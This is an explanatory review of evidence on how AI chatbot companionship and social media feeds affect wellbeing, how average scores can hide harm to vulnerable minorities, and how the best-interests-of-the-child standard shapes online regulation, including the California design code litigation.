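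Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reverse causation could explain their results, and some of their data fit this explanation. People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to use chatbots for companionship and had lower wellbeing. In a model that included the size of these networks, the companionship coefficient was −0.22 instead of −0.48, although that model left out intensity of use.

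In the survey, more intense chatbot use went with higher wellbeing overall, but not among people who mainly wanted companionship. The coefficient on intensity was 0.30 for other users and about zero (0.30 − 0.31) for companionship users. The gap between the groups therefore widens with intensity because heavy users in the other group report higher wellbeing than light users, while heavy and light companionship users report about the same. The intensity scale may partly measure enthusiasm, since five of its seven questions are about attitudes, such as emotional connection to chatbots.

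The pattern differs for willingness to share personal matters. Among companionship users, those more willing to confide in chatbots had lower wellbeing (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30). Between people, such openness usually goes with higher wellbeing. Confiding in a chatbot may do people less good than confiding in a person, or unhappier people may have more to confide. Neither this pattern nor the one for intensity appeared when the researchers identified companionship users by how users described the relationship.

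Press accounts have overstated the findings. For example, Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026) says that users with few friends felt lonelier after seeking emotional support from chatbots. But the survey measured each person only once, so it can't show that anyone became lonelier. The survey also found no evidence that companionship was more strongly linked to low wellbeing among people with small social networks.

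Repeated surveys can help separate cause from effect, because a cause has to come first. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a 12-month study by Folk and Dunn of adults in four English-speaking countries. Loneliness predicted later use of chatbots for companionship, and such use predicted later loneliness. If both effects are real, they could reinforce each other. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a follow-up on Character.AI by largely the same team as the first survey, found that sustained companionship use predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because people spent less time with others.

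These studies make it less likely that reverse causation fully explains the results, but something else could still cause both the chatbot use and the changes that follow it. A man whose wife is dying may start talking to a chatbot in March, see fewer people in June and feel worse in September, and her illness could explain all three.

### What the experiments found

Random assignment removes this problem, but only for what the researchers assign, and three large experiments assigned different things. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the four-week trial that MIT ran with OpenAI. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In the third, Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants.

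| Experiment | People | What differed between groups | Length | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | Text or one of two voices, and the type of topic | 4 weeks, at least 5 minutes a day | Loneliness lower by 0.03 to 0.04 with voice than with text, for equal time spent |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 | Personal advice or a chat about hobbies | One 20-minute conversation | Wellbeing 0.09 lower with advice right afterwards, no detectable difference after 2–3 weeks |
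| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 14 days without AI assistants or 1 day | 2 weeks, plus a survey 2 weeks later | Loneliness 0.10 sd lower on average during the two weeks, 0.16 sd lower at the later survey |

Only the experiment by Zhao and colleagues compares using AI with largely going without it.

Fang and colleagues assigned each participant one version of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one type of conversation (personal, non-personal or free choice), which made nine groups. On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end than at the start but socialized slightly less. No group went without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused both changes.

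In the result that drew the most attention, people who used the chatbot longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for where they had started. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, so this is a correlation within an experiment, and reverse causation remains possible. Some people might have talked to the chatbot more because they were having a bad month.

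The comparison of voice and text has a subtler problem. It is between people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, but the voices themselves made people talk longer. People used the two voices for 5.6 and 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. A participant who typed for six minutes was therefore unusually keen, while one who spoke to the expressive voice for six minutes was typical. Comparing these different kinds of people undoes part of the random assignment. In any case, the estimated advantages of voice are tiny relative to the standard deviation of initial loneliness scores, which was 0.77 points.

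In the trial, with equal time spent, participants who had personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, dependence was more strongly linked to time spent in non-personal conversations. Both findings on dependence are the opposite of what we would expect if it came mainly from emotional talk. However, dependence was low throughout, and the researchers first measured it after a week of use, so they could have missed changes in the first few days.

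In the British experiment, eight of the nine groups discussed their health, career or a relationship with GPT-4o, and the ninth talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people in those eight groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it.

Following the advice did not make them measurably better off than the hobby group. At the follow-up, the estimated difference in a wellbeing score combining ten questionnaires was −0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04. The immediate drop of 0.09 was also relative to the hobby group, so it doesn't mean that advice made people unhappy. Luettgau and colleagues believe the hobby conversations gave people a temporary lift. Because both groups talked to a chatbot, the experiment can't show whether that is better than not using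 one.

The averages might have hidden harm to a few people, so the researchers also counted those whose symptoms of depression or anxiety became clinically worse. The share was about 6% to 8% in every group, including the hobby group. Without that comparison, the worsening could have been mistaken for an effect of the chatbot's advice. A filter also blocked potentially harmful replies that would otherwise have reached 22 participants. Ordinary users wouldn't have had this protection.

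The abstention trial comes closest to testing what AI use does to people. Zhao and colleagues recruited Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would give up AI for $40 a week. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses and checked whether participants had sent messages to ChatGPT from other devices. Over two weeks, participants who abstained saw more people in person (0.18 sd) and felt more supported (0.10 sd) than the comparison group. Time spent working didn't differ detectably between the groups.

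The drop in loneliness of 0.10 sd is small and uncertain. Its p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% interval from about −0.19 to −0.01. The later figure of 0.16 sd has an even wider interval, from roughly −0.30 to −0.03, so it doesn't show that the effect grew. As in the Facebook experiments, participants' expectations may explain some of the effect. The abstaining group was also more likely to complete the survey at the end of the two weeks (about 86%, compared with 74% of the comparison group). If the people who left the comparison group were its least lonely members, the effect would look larger than it was. The researchers' corrections for dropout gave similar results, but weighting can't account for differences they didn't measure.

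Abstaining had no detectable effect on mood or broader psychological wellbeing. But the later survey could have missed an improvement in mood as large as the one people got from quitting Facebook for six weeks, because its margin of error for mood (about ±0.14 sd) was more than twice that size.

About 84% of these participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in participants' conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. If this explains the result, an assistant can make people lonelier by answering questions they would otherwise have asked each other. A classifier that searches for signs of emotional attachment would not detect this, because asking for a recipe shows no such signs.

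### Evidence that chatbots help

Other studies report benefits, especially right after a conversation. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes several. In one, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In a six-week study, college students assigned a wellness-oriented companion reported better emotional and general wellbeing than those not assigned one.

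The results also depend on what the chatbot is compared with. In another study, texting a companion chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen peer. The peers had briefly met in person first, which may have given them an advantage, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. The comparison with YouTube is more relevant for people who would otherwise watch videos alone, and the comparison with a peer is more relevant for those who would otherwise text a friend.

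A chatbot could provide short-term relief and still cause long-term harm. Like his mood, the widower's loneliness could ease during each evening's conversation but worsen over the whole day if he sees less of his friends. A study that questioned him only before and after each conversation would find an improvement every time.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) found signs of mixed effects among users of companion apps. It combines users' own accounts with quasi-experiments on social media data, which compare similar groups without assigning people to them at random. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes the effects as highly dependent on context and quotes Aledavood as saying that "we don’t yet know what these systems are doing to us".

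The wellness companion was also a different kind of product from a general assistant or a Character.AI persona. Zhang and colleagues note that therapy-oriented chatbots can produce good outcomes when developers design them for psychological support. Results for such products are weak evidence about the effects of a chatbot that plays a jealous boyfriend, and vice versa.

### Is "addiction" the right word?

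At CHI 2026, a conference on human–computer interaction, researchers from the University of British Columbia argued that some people are addicted to chatbots. According to UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, the researchers examined 334 Reddit posts by people who called themselves addicted or worried they might be. They compared the posts with six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict and relapse, and identified three main patterns: role play in fantasy worlds, emotional attachment, and endless loops of questions and answers. One user kept deleting and reinstalling an app, and another reported chest pain when not chatting.

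Addiction to AI is not a clinical diagnosis, and Dongwook Yoon, the paper's senior author, complains that some researchers deny it is a real issue. The posts can't settle this dispute, because the study covers only people who already described their own use in terms of addiction. The posts show that some users are distressed and have tried and failed to stop, but not how many, or whether a clinician would find an addiction or an underlying depression.

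Heavy use alone is a poor test of unhealthy reliance. Fang and colleagues cite video game research in which intensely involved players did better than lonely players who played more casually. They therefore used one scale for emotional dependence, such as distress at being separated from the chatbot, and another for compulsive use that damages the rest of a person's life. A person can score high on one and low on the other. The widower might badly miss his chatbot over a weekend without it but never neglect anything because of it, while a student who can't stop asking a chatbot questions may feel no affection for it.

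*Digital Addiction*, an economics paper, defines addiction as habit formation plus self-control problems, which avoids the clinical question. The abstention trial partly tested for habit formation. Two weeks after it ended, people who had abstained for longer reported spending less time on AI than the comparison group (0.43 sd), but the ChatGPT records that some of them shared showed no significant difference. The trial didn't test self-control, but researchers could do so by offering chatbot users a tool for limiting their use, like the one Allcott and colleagues used.

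"Attachment" has different problems. In psychology, it means a bond with someone a person turns to for comfort in distress, and *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* applies the idea to AI companions that serve as a "safe haven". The word fits the widower better than "addiction" does, but it leaves out the people caught in loops of questions and answers. Attachment alone also isn't evidence of harm, since people are attached to their spouses and parents. "Companionship" is disputable too, because it implies that the feeling is mutual, though Zhang and colleagues say they use it only as a description.

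The choice of word affects which remedies seem appropriate. "Addiction" suggests limits on use or abstinence, but taking a chatbot away from someone who is attached to it may feel like a bereavement, as some users said when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. In the Reddit posts, people who had formed emotional attachments said building relationships with other people reduced their dependence most. Other changes make sense whatever the bond is called. For example, Character.AI could remove the message warning people who try to delete their accounts that they will lose "the love we shared".

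## Whom do average wellbeing scores hide?

If a chatbot or a feed seriously harms only a few of its users, the average across all of them may show nothing wrong. Suppose a new version raises wellbeing by 0.02 sd for 95% of users and lowers it by 0.30 sd for the other 5%. The average change is:

0.95 × 0.02 − 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.019 − 0.015 = +0.004 sd

Each person in the smaller group has lost five times the average wellbeing gain from quitting Facebook for six weeks, but the average score makes the new version look harmless, or even slightly beneficial.

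The people it harms may also disappear from the data. If half of them quit or feel too distressed to answer the survey, the measured gain triples to about 0.012 sd, assuming they started out as well off as everyone else. If they started 1 sd below other users' average, the measured gain rises to about 0.04 sd, because the survey has lost some of its lowest scores. Weighting the answers can't fully correct this when distress determines who responds.

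### Do effects differ between people?

Researchers at the University of Amsterdam and elsewhere study whether social media affects people differently by surveying the same teenagers repeatedly. For each teenager, they estimate whether more use goes with feeling better or worse than usual. *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 63 Dutch teenagers six times a day for a week. *Investigating Heterogeneity in (Social) Media Effects* (Valkenburg, Beyens and Keijsers, 2024) describes a larger, three-week study. The longest of the three studies, *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues, 2025), collected 44,211 diary entries over about 100 days.

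| Study | Teenagers | Kind of use | Average link with wellbeing | Worse | Little or no difference | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyens and colleagues | 63 | Passive use, such as scrolling | None detected | 10% | 44% | 46% |
| Study described by Valkenburg and colleagues | 387 | Browsing | 0.00 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| van der Wal and colleagues | 479 | Time on their three main platforms | −0.08 | 64% | 24% | 11% |

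In the first two studies, an average near zero hides teenagers who feel worse after scrolling and others who feel better. The third study, by van der Wal and colleagues, found far more negative links. Its data were from 2023, after TikTok had become popular. Time on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram was linked to lower wellbeing, while Snapchat had a slightly positive link and WhatsApp had none. However, participants reported their use and their happiness on the same evening, so some may have scrolled more because they were already unhappy.

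In *How should we investigate variation in the relation between social media and well-being?*, Johannes, Masur and colleagues (2024) object to sorting people this way because it mixes real differences with noise. Suppose social media has no effect on anyone, and a researcher calculates a separate correlation for each person from 100 observations. Chance alone would put about 31% of people below −0.05 and another 31% above +0.05, the cutoffs in the two larger studies. The researcher could then wrongly conclude that social media harms almost a third of teenagers and helps as many.

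Valkenburg and colleagues reply that their statistical models can separate true variation from noise. These models move each person's estimate towards the group average, and move it further when the data are sparse. But in the study of 387 teenagers, at most 5% had a significantly negative effect and 3% a significantly positive one, and ordinary significance tests would produce about 2.5% of each by chance.

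The number of vulnerable people also depends on how large an effect has to be to matter. Johannes and colleagues reanalysed the 2020 results for passive Instagram use. An extra five minutes was associated with an average change of +0.06 on a seven-point happiness scale, and the effect varied between teenagers with a standard deviation of 0.24. On these numbers, five minutes would change happiness by a full point, in either direction, for fewer than one teenager in 10,000. But a full point is a large effect for five minutes of use, and if a drop of 0.3 points is enough to matter, about 7% of teenagers are vulnerable. Johannes and colleagues therefore want researchers to set the threshold before they see the data.

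Vulnerability may not last, either. In *Changing or stable?*, Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues (2024) studied 297 teenagers for three weeks and again about six months later. Each teenager's estimated effects in the two periods correlated at only 0.05 to 0.25. Noise would lower this correlation, and the first Covid-19 lockdown fell between the two periods. Still, a company could not rely in June on a list of vulnerable users it made in November.

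### Instagram's research on body image

Companies have done their own research on vulnerable users. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) quotes an internal Facebook slide from 2019: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls".

Facebook's head of research objected that the figure covered only girls who said they were struggling with their body image. According to *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021), 22% of these girls said Instagram made the problem better and 45.5% said it made no difference, leaving about a third who said it made things worse. On the other 11 issues in the survey, such as loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls affected said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

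The sample was also small. Michigan Public (2021) reported that the figure was based on 150 respondents out of a few thousand. Even if Facebook had chosen them at random, the margin of error would be about 7 or 8 percentage points. The girls were also giving their own opinion of how Instagram affected them, which can't establish that it did.

Raychoudhury's correction matters because a third of girls with body image issues is far fewer than a third of all girls, but the finding is no less serious for those with these issues. If "worse" is scored as −1 and "better" as +1, their answers average about −0.1, even though more than half of them reported an effect.

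The company made a similar objection to a slide about suicidal thoughts, according to which 6% of American teenagers and 13% of British teenagers who had such thoughts traced them to Instagram. In annotations added to the 2019 slides when it released them in 2021, Facebook explained that the chart left out teenagers who said none of their problems had started on Instagram, which roughly doubled the percentages. It preferred to say that 16 respondents, or about 1% of everyone surveyed, had suicidal thoughts that they felt began there. The survey covered about 2,600 teenagers, so the share was closer to 0.6%, or 6,000 in every million. The company surveyed only accounts with up-to-date email addresses, so that rate can't be projected onto all teenage users.

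Facebook also warned that teenagers who are dissatisfied with their lives may be more likely to blame Instagram, since they reported worse experiences in every part of life. Some of the slides' most striking conclusions came from interviews with 40 teenagers the company recruited because they had had bad experiences. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, conceded to Wells and colleagues that some of the problems might affect people enormously even if they weren't widespread.

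Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, which carries a Reuters report, describes a later internal study in which Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year and checked samples of the content they saw by hand. For the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, posts that dwelt on or judged people's bodies, or concerned disordered eating, made up 10.5% of what they saw. For the others, the share was 3.3%. The average over the whole sample would have been 4.7%.

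Meta's researchers stressed that they could not tell which came first, since unhappy teenagers might be seeking such posts out. The company's spokesman said that since July 2025 Instagram had halved the age-restricted content it showed teenagers. Even if the teenagers did seek the posts out, a feed that ranks by predicted engagement would show them more, as it would for the viewer of diet videos.

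### Counting sessions or counting people

Averages can also mislead because some people use a product far more than others. Cunningham and colleagues note that a small fraction of users commonly accounts for most engagement. Suppose an app asks users after each session whether they were satisfied. It has 900 light users who open it once a day and 100 heavy users who open it 20 times a day. The heavy users are a tenth of the people but produce 2,000 of the 2,900 daily sessions.

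| Version | Light users satisfied | Heavy users satisfied | Average by session | Average by person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80% | 40% | 52% | 76% |
| New | 75% | 50% | 58% | 73% |

The new version is better when scores are averaged over sessions but worse when they are averaged over people. A company that surveys random sessions will see the improvement unless it corrects for how often each person appears. The same imbalance affects ranking models, which learn mostly from heavy users' behaviour if every view counts equally in training.

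Counting by person suits a question about how many users are content, but it gives little weight to the 100 people who spend the most time in the app and may have the most to lose. Counting by session reflects how much time people spend unsatisfied, but the average can change even when each session is just as satisfying as before. If the heavy users of the old version cut back to 10 sessions a day, average satisfaction by session rises from 52% to 59%. A company can avoid both problems by reporting the two groups separately.

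The heavy users may also be unhappy for reasons unrelated to the app. *Ten Myths About the Effect of Social Media Use on Well-Being* argues that links between social media and wellbeing mostly reflect which people use it in which ways. To find out whether a new version harms heavy users, the company has to compare heavy users who have it with heavy users who don't. It should classify them by how much they used the app before the test, because the new version may change their use.

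Staff at the platforms disagree about how often such differences matter. Several told Cunningham and colleagues that they frequently see people respond differently to a ranking change depending on country, age or frequency of use. Others had found that most changes have a similar proportional effect on everyone. Even then, the absolute effect can differ between groups. If Instagram cut the share of body-focused posts by a tenth for every teenager in Meta's study, that share would fall by about one percentage point for the vulnerable group and a third of a point for the rest.

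### How a company can protect a minority

The simplest remedy is to report quantiles as well as the average. If the 5% of users harmed by the new version were already the least happy, the 2nd percentile (the score that only 2% of users fall below) drops by 0.30 sd, which a large survey would detect. But quantiles describe the distribution of scores and don't track individual people. If wellbeing follows a bell curve and the harmed users are spread evenly along it, the share of users below the old 5th percentile stays at 5.0%, because the many small gains offset the few large losses.

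A company can find such harm more easily if it names the groups it worries about before the test and sets a minimum standard for each. It might decide that no launch may lower wellbeing by more than 0.05 sd among teenagers, or among people who have said that the app makes them feel bad about their bodies. If it has correctly guessed who the 5% are, it needs only about 175 respondents from that group on each version to have a good chance of detecting a loss of 0.30 sd. It would need almost a million on each version to detect the average change of 0.004 sd.

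Proving that a group is safe is harder. With a margin of 0.05 sd, the company needs about 6,300 respondents from the group on each version. A random survey of all users would need 126,000 responses per version to include that many, so the company would do better to survey the group directly.

A third remedy changes the objective of the recommender itself. Cunningham and colleagues describe work from 2021 by Singh and colleagues on YouTube's recommender, which aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it, not among users on average. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the method seeks as much positive feedback as possible while limiting users' cumulative exposure to health risks. It relies on a quantity called conditional value at risk (CVaR), which here is the average exposure among the most exposed 5%:

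CVaR = c + (average of max(X − c, 0))/0.05

X is a user's exposure and c is the cutoff that separates the top 5% from everyone else. The term max(X − c, 0) is zero for users below the cutoff, so only exposure above it adds to the penalty. In a common form of this training, the system maximizes:

Average positive feedback − λ × (CVaR − limit)

The weight λ rises as long as CVaR exceeds the limit, so training increasingly penalizes the recommendations that lead people into the tail. The next table compares two invented feeds.

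| Feed | Unhealthy videos a week, 95 users | Unhealthy videos a week, 5 users | Average | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 41 | 3.0 | 41 |
| B | 3 | 13 | 3.5 | 13 |

A recommender that minimizes average exposure selects feed A, while one that minimizes CVaR selects feed B, even though most users see more unhealthy videos in feed B. Minimizing CVaR can also reduce engagement. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) applied a similar method to ad recommendation, which lowered the expected total clicks per user but improved the worst outcomes. The worst outcomes there were users who clicked very little, which shows that the method protects people only from whatever the company chooses to measure.

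Exposure is an imperfect measure of harm. The top 5% by exposure may include a contented athlete who watches fitness videos all day but not a girl who is made miserable by three a week. The company also can't limit exposure to content it doesn't detect. Meta's existing screening tools, built to catch rule-breaking posts, missed 98.5% of the sensitive content in its study of teenagers.

Other protections don't depend on identifying anyone. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that people can see a lot of questionable content without asking for it, because they joined groups where it is common. A platform can stop recommending such groups to anyone.

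### What can go wrong in the search for vulnerable groups

A company that checks enough subgroups will see apparent harm even where there is none. Five age bands, four levels of use and two sexes make 40 subgroups. If a new version affects nobody, each subgroup has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant loss. With 40 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The company might then withdraw a good feature because it appeared to harm men in their forties who open the app twice a week.

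The usual method, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 40 tests, each subgroup then needs about twice as many respondents to keep the same chance of detecting a real effect, so real effects are hardest to detect in small groups. Van der Wal and colleagues found signs that girls were more likely than boys to experience mostly negative effects, but no difference between particular groups remained significant after this correction. They suspect that some of their groups were too small. A company can instead name a few groups in advance and treat any other harm it finds as a suspicion to test on new users. A false alarm has a 2.5% chance of recurring in that second test.

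A company may have the least right to identify the groups that matter most. To check on people with eating disorders or depression, it would need health information that many of them wouldn't want it to have, and it could also use that information to sell them things. Singh and colleagues' approach is less intrusive in this respect, because it requires a record of what people watched but no diagnosis.

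A product can treat vulnerable people differently even if its maker declines to collect such data. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who reviewed Meta's study for Reuters, said it supported the idea that Instagram profiles teenagers with psychological vulnerabilities and feeds them more harmful content. A ranking model can do this without any label for eating disorders, by learning which posts hold a particular girl's attention.

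### Total benefit or priority for the worst off?

Even with perfect information, the company would still have to decide whether to launch the version in the opening example. With a million users, 950,000 people gain 0.02 sd each, or 19,000 sd in total, and 50,000 lose 0.30 sd each, or 15,000 sd in total. A utilitarian who cares only about the sum would launch it.

Prioritarians hold that a benefit or loss matters more the worse off the person is. If the 50,000 are worse off than the others, the company should reject the version if it gives their losses more than about 1.27 times the weight of other people's gains (19,000/15,000). On a stricter view, only the worst-off group counts, so the company should reject the version however much the others gain. Few people would accept this in every case, because a tiny loss to the worst-off group would outweigh any benefit to everyone else.

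Giving priority to the worst off doesn't necessarily protect the people who lose. If the 50,000 were the app's happiest users, a prioritarian would be more willing to launch than a utilitarian. Someone could still object that a company shouldn't seriously harm some people to give others a benefit they would hardly notice. On that view, 15 gains of 0.02 sd don't make up for one loss of 0.30 sd, even though they add up to the same amount. If the users are children, legal duties also limit the choice.

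The company can reduce the conflict by withholding the new version from people it would harm, even with a poor method of identifying them. Suppose the method identifies half of the 5% and wrongly excludes a tenth of everyone else. The average gain rises from 0.004 to about 0.010 sd, so a utilitarian would also prefer this plan. But 25,000 people would still lose 0.30 sd each, and 95,000 would miss a small benefit because the company mistook them for vulnerable.

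## What does the best interests of the child require of online services and AI?

A company has less freedom to accept a large loss for a few users in exchange for small gains for most when those users are children. Several of the laws that limit it start from Article 3(1) of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, under which "the best interests of the child shall be a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children, meaning anyone under 18.

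The convention binds governments, though the United States has never ratified it. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 14* (2013), the official interpretation of Article 3(1), requires governments to make sure private companies also assess children's interests and give them this priority.

The committee treats best interests as three things. It is a right, so a child can demand that anyone who makes a decision about her assesses her interests and gives them priority. It is a principle of interpretation, so when a law has two possible readings, courts should choose the one that serves children better. It is also a rule of procedure, so before the company behind the video app turns on autoplay for teenagers, it should examine how this could help or harm them, then explain what it took their interests to be and how it weighed them against everything else.

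"Primary" means that children's interests carry more weight than ordinary considerations but can still be outweighed, except in adoption cases, where they are "paramount" under the convention. Anyone who decides against a child's interests has to name the competing reasons and show why they weigh more in that case, not just state in general terms that other considerations prevail.

### Why a good average doesn't satisfy the standard

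A child's best interests are much broader than a wellbeing score, though a company might treat them as one for its younger users. The committee's list of what to assess includes the child's views, identity, family relationships, safety, vulnerability, health and education, and it is open-ended. No right in the convention ranks above another, and an adult's opinion of what is good for a child can't override her rights. Suppose that scanning teenagers' private messages would let an app raise their average mood by 0.05 standard deviations. A company that maximized mood would scan them, but the convention would require it to justify the loss of privacy separately.

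Children must also be heard. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child considers a decision defective if it ignores the views of the children it affects, and it gives those views more weight as children mature. A satisfaction survey only partly meets this requirement, because the company picks the question. A girl who gives the app four out of five can't add that autoplay is fine but notifications at midnight are not. For decisions that affect many children, the committee wants governments to hear a representative sample. Its *General comment No. 25* (2021), which applies the convention to digital technology, extends this to companies that develop digital products. The comment draws on a consultation with 709 children in 28 countries.

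One child's interests are not the same as those of children in general. If the users of the version that seriously harmed 5% of people were 14 years old, the company couldn't decide to launch it on the small average gain alone. It would have to look for a version that didn't harm the 5%, and justify whatever harm remained. But the standard doesn't automatically rule out a launch that harms some children. When one child's interests conflict with those of other children, the committee asks for a compromise, case by case.

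One passage of General comment No. 25 conflicts with some attempts to optimize for wellbeing. The committee wants governments to ensure that automated systems don't influence children's behaviour or emotions, and it lists inferring a child's emotions among the practices to prohibit. Read literally, this rules out a feed that infers a girl is sad and picks videos to cheer her up, even if the videos help. A narrower reading is that the committee objects only to manipulation, since it also welcomes digital services that help children improve their wellbeing, but it doesn't say how to distinguish the two.

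### From the treaty to design codes

The UK turned the best-interests standard into design rules with its Children's Code, a statutory code of practice under data protection law that has applied in full since September 2021. Standard 1 makes children's best interests a primary consideration in the design of any online service they are likely to use, whether or not it is meant for them. Standard 2 requires an impact assessment, in which the company sets out what it does with children's data, what could go wrong and how it will reduce the risk. The code covers only personal data, but personalized feeds depend on it.

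Article 28 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that minors can use to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 recommend private accounts by default and switching off features such as autoplay and streaks. They also recommend that feeds rely more on what children say they want than on how they behave. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them as a benchmark when it judges whether a platform complies.

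California's legislature unanimously passed its own Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, modelled on the British code, in 2022. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued before it took effect, and courts have blocked some or all of it ever since. The latest appeal ruling, the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), left its main provisions in the following position in March 2026:

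| Provision | Position after the ruling |
|---|---|
| Assess and reduce risks to children before offering a service | Blocked since an earlier appeal in 2024 |
| Don't use a child's data in ways that are materially detrimental to her wellbeing | Blocked as too vague |
| Don't profile children by default, or keep or reuse data unnecessarily, without a compelling reason that this is in their best interests | Blocked as too vague |
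| Don't use dark patterns to lead children into materially detrimental actions | Blocked as too vague |
| Estimate users' ages, or give everyone the protections meant for children | No longer blocked, back before the lower court |
| The Act as a whole | No longer blocked, back before the lower court |

Both sides could call this ruling a victory. NetChoice counts five of the six provisions it challenged as still blocked. Johnson (2026), who filed a brief supporting the law for Common Sense Media, stresses in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* that the court has twice lifted most of the lower court's order. The provisions that rely on best interests and wellbeing are among those still blocked. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the state had agreed to hold off enforcement during an earlier round of the case, so even the parts that aren't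 blocked may go unenforced for some time.

The court lifted the order against the whole Act without deciding that the Act is constitutional. NetChoice had challenged the law in all its applications, so it had to show that the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. But it focused on companies that publish content and offered no evidence about others the law might cover, such as ride-sharing and ticketing services.

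### Is "best interests" too vague to enforce?

California argued that "best interests" is clear enough because family courts already use it. The Ninth Circuit replied that a family judge applies it to one child, with detailed evidence about her life, while the state's code would have required a company to decide in advance what is in the interests of every child who might use its service. The ban on "materially detrimental" uses of data had the opposite problem, because a company could violate it by harming a single child. The state gave clear examples, such as using a child's data to connect her with an abuser. The court considered these examples extreme and asked instead about sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings.

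Most of the research on feeds and wellbeing is about those effects. The uncertainty was also expensive, because the penalties were up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. If autoplay cost 100,000 children some sleep and a regulator considered that material, a negligent company could owe up to $250 million.

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child admits that the concept is flexible enough to be abused. Governments have used it to justify racist policies, and parents have used it to further their own interests in custody disputes. To make the concept workable, the committee requires an assessment, participation by children and written reasons, rather than prescribing what is best in every situation. California's impact assessment was a similar procedure, but the court blocked it in 2024 because it made companies give opinions on harmful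 content, which probably violates their freedom of speech. American courts have also objected to the open-ended standard itself.

A legislature can avoid much of the vagueness by regulating a feature instead of an effect. Another California law, SB 976, requires a parent's consent before a platform shows a minor an "addictive feed", which it defines by whether the feed uses information about the user to personalize content. A company knows whether its feed does this, even if it can't predict which children will lose sleep. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit left most of that law in place. *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* (Field, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal judge again refused to block it for Meta, Google and TikTok, and held that algorithms that predict what users will find interesting are not protected speech.

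The rule is clear, but it applies regardless of the feed's purpose. If the video app used survey answers to show a girl more bicycle lessons and fewer street fights, it would still need her parents' consent because the feed would be personalized, while a chronological feed full of street fights would not require consent.

### Age checks and parents' consent

A company can't treat children differently unless it knows which users are children. NetChoice argues that the California code would in practice force companies to collect sensitive documents from all users, and so make children's data less secure. The Ninth Circuit was not convinced, because the state had offered evidence of ways to estimate age without collecting new data, and because a company could skip the estimate by giving every user the privacy protections meant for children.

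The second answer works well for privacy settings, which adults may also welcome, but badly where protecting children means withholding something adults want, such as a personalized feed or frank conversation with a chatbot. In those cases, a company has to either find out users' ages or apply the same restrictions to adults.

Many American states have chosen parental consent. Federal appeals courts lifted orders against three such laws or age-check laws in 2026:

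- In Ohio, one judge answered the vagueness argument by writing that "a statute is not vague just because it has a wide berth", according to Biometric Update's *Court lifts block on Ohio’s age assurance law for social media*.
- In Georgia, the court ruled on October 15 that NetChoice had offered no evidence that most applications of the law would be unconstitutional, according to the attorney general's release in Valdosta Today's *Georgia Wins Appeal in Legal Battle Over Social Media Parental Consent Law* (2026).
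- In Mississippi, the court found too little evidence to protect nine named platforms. NetChoice's Paul Taske called the ruling one about "procedure and paperwork" in Biometric Update's *Mississippi age checks survive court challenge as Indiana hits VPN limits*.

Taske has a point, since the Georgia and Mississippi cases both went back to lower courts. But the rulings let states enforce these laws in the meantime.

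Parental consent is a different safeguard from the best-interests standard. Consent lets a child use a product as it is, without requiring the company to make it better for her. A parent can also refuse something the child needs. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child therefore wants online counselling services to be exempt from any parental consent requirement, and warns that the danger to a child sometimes comes from her parents.

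### Rules for AI that children use

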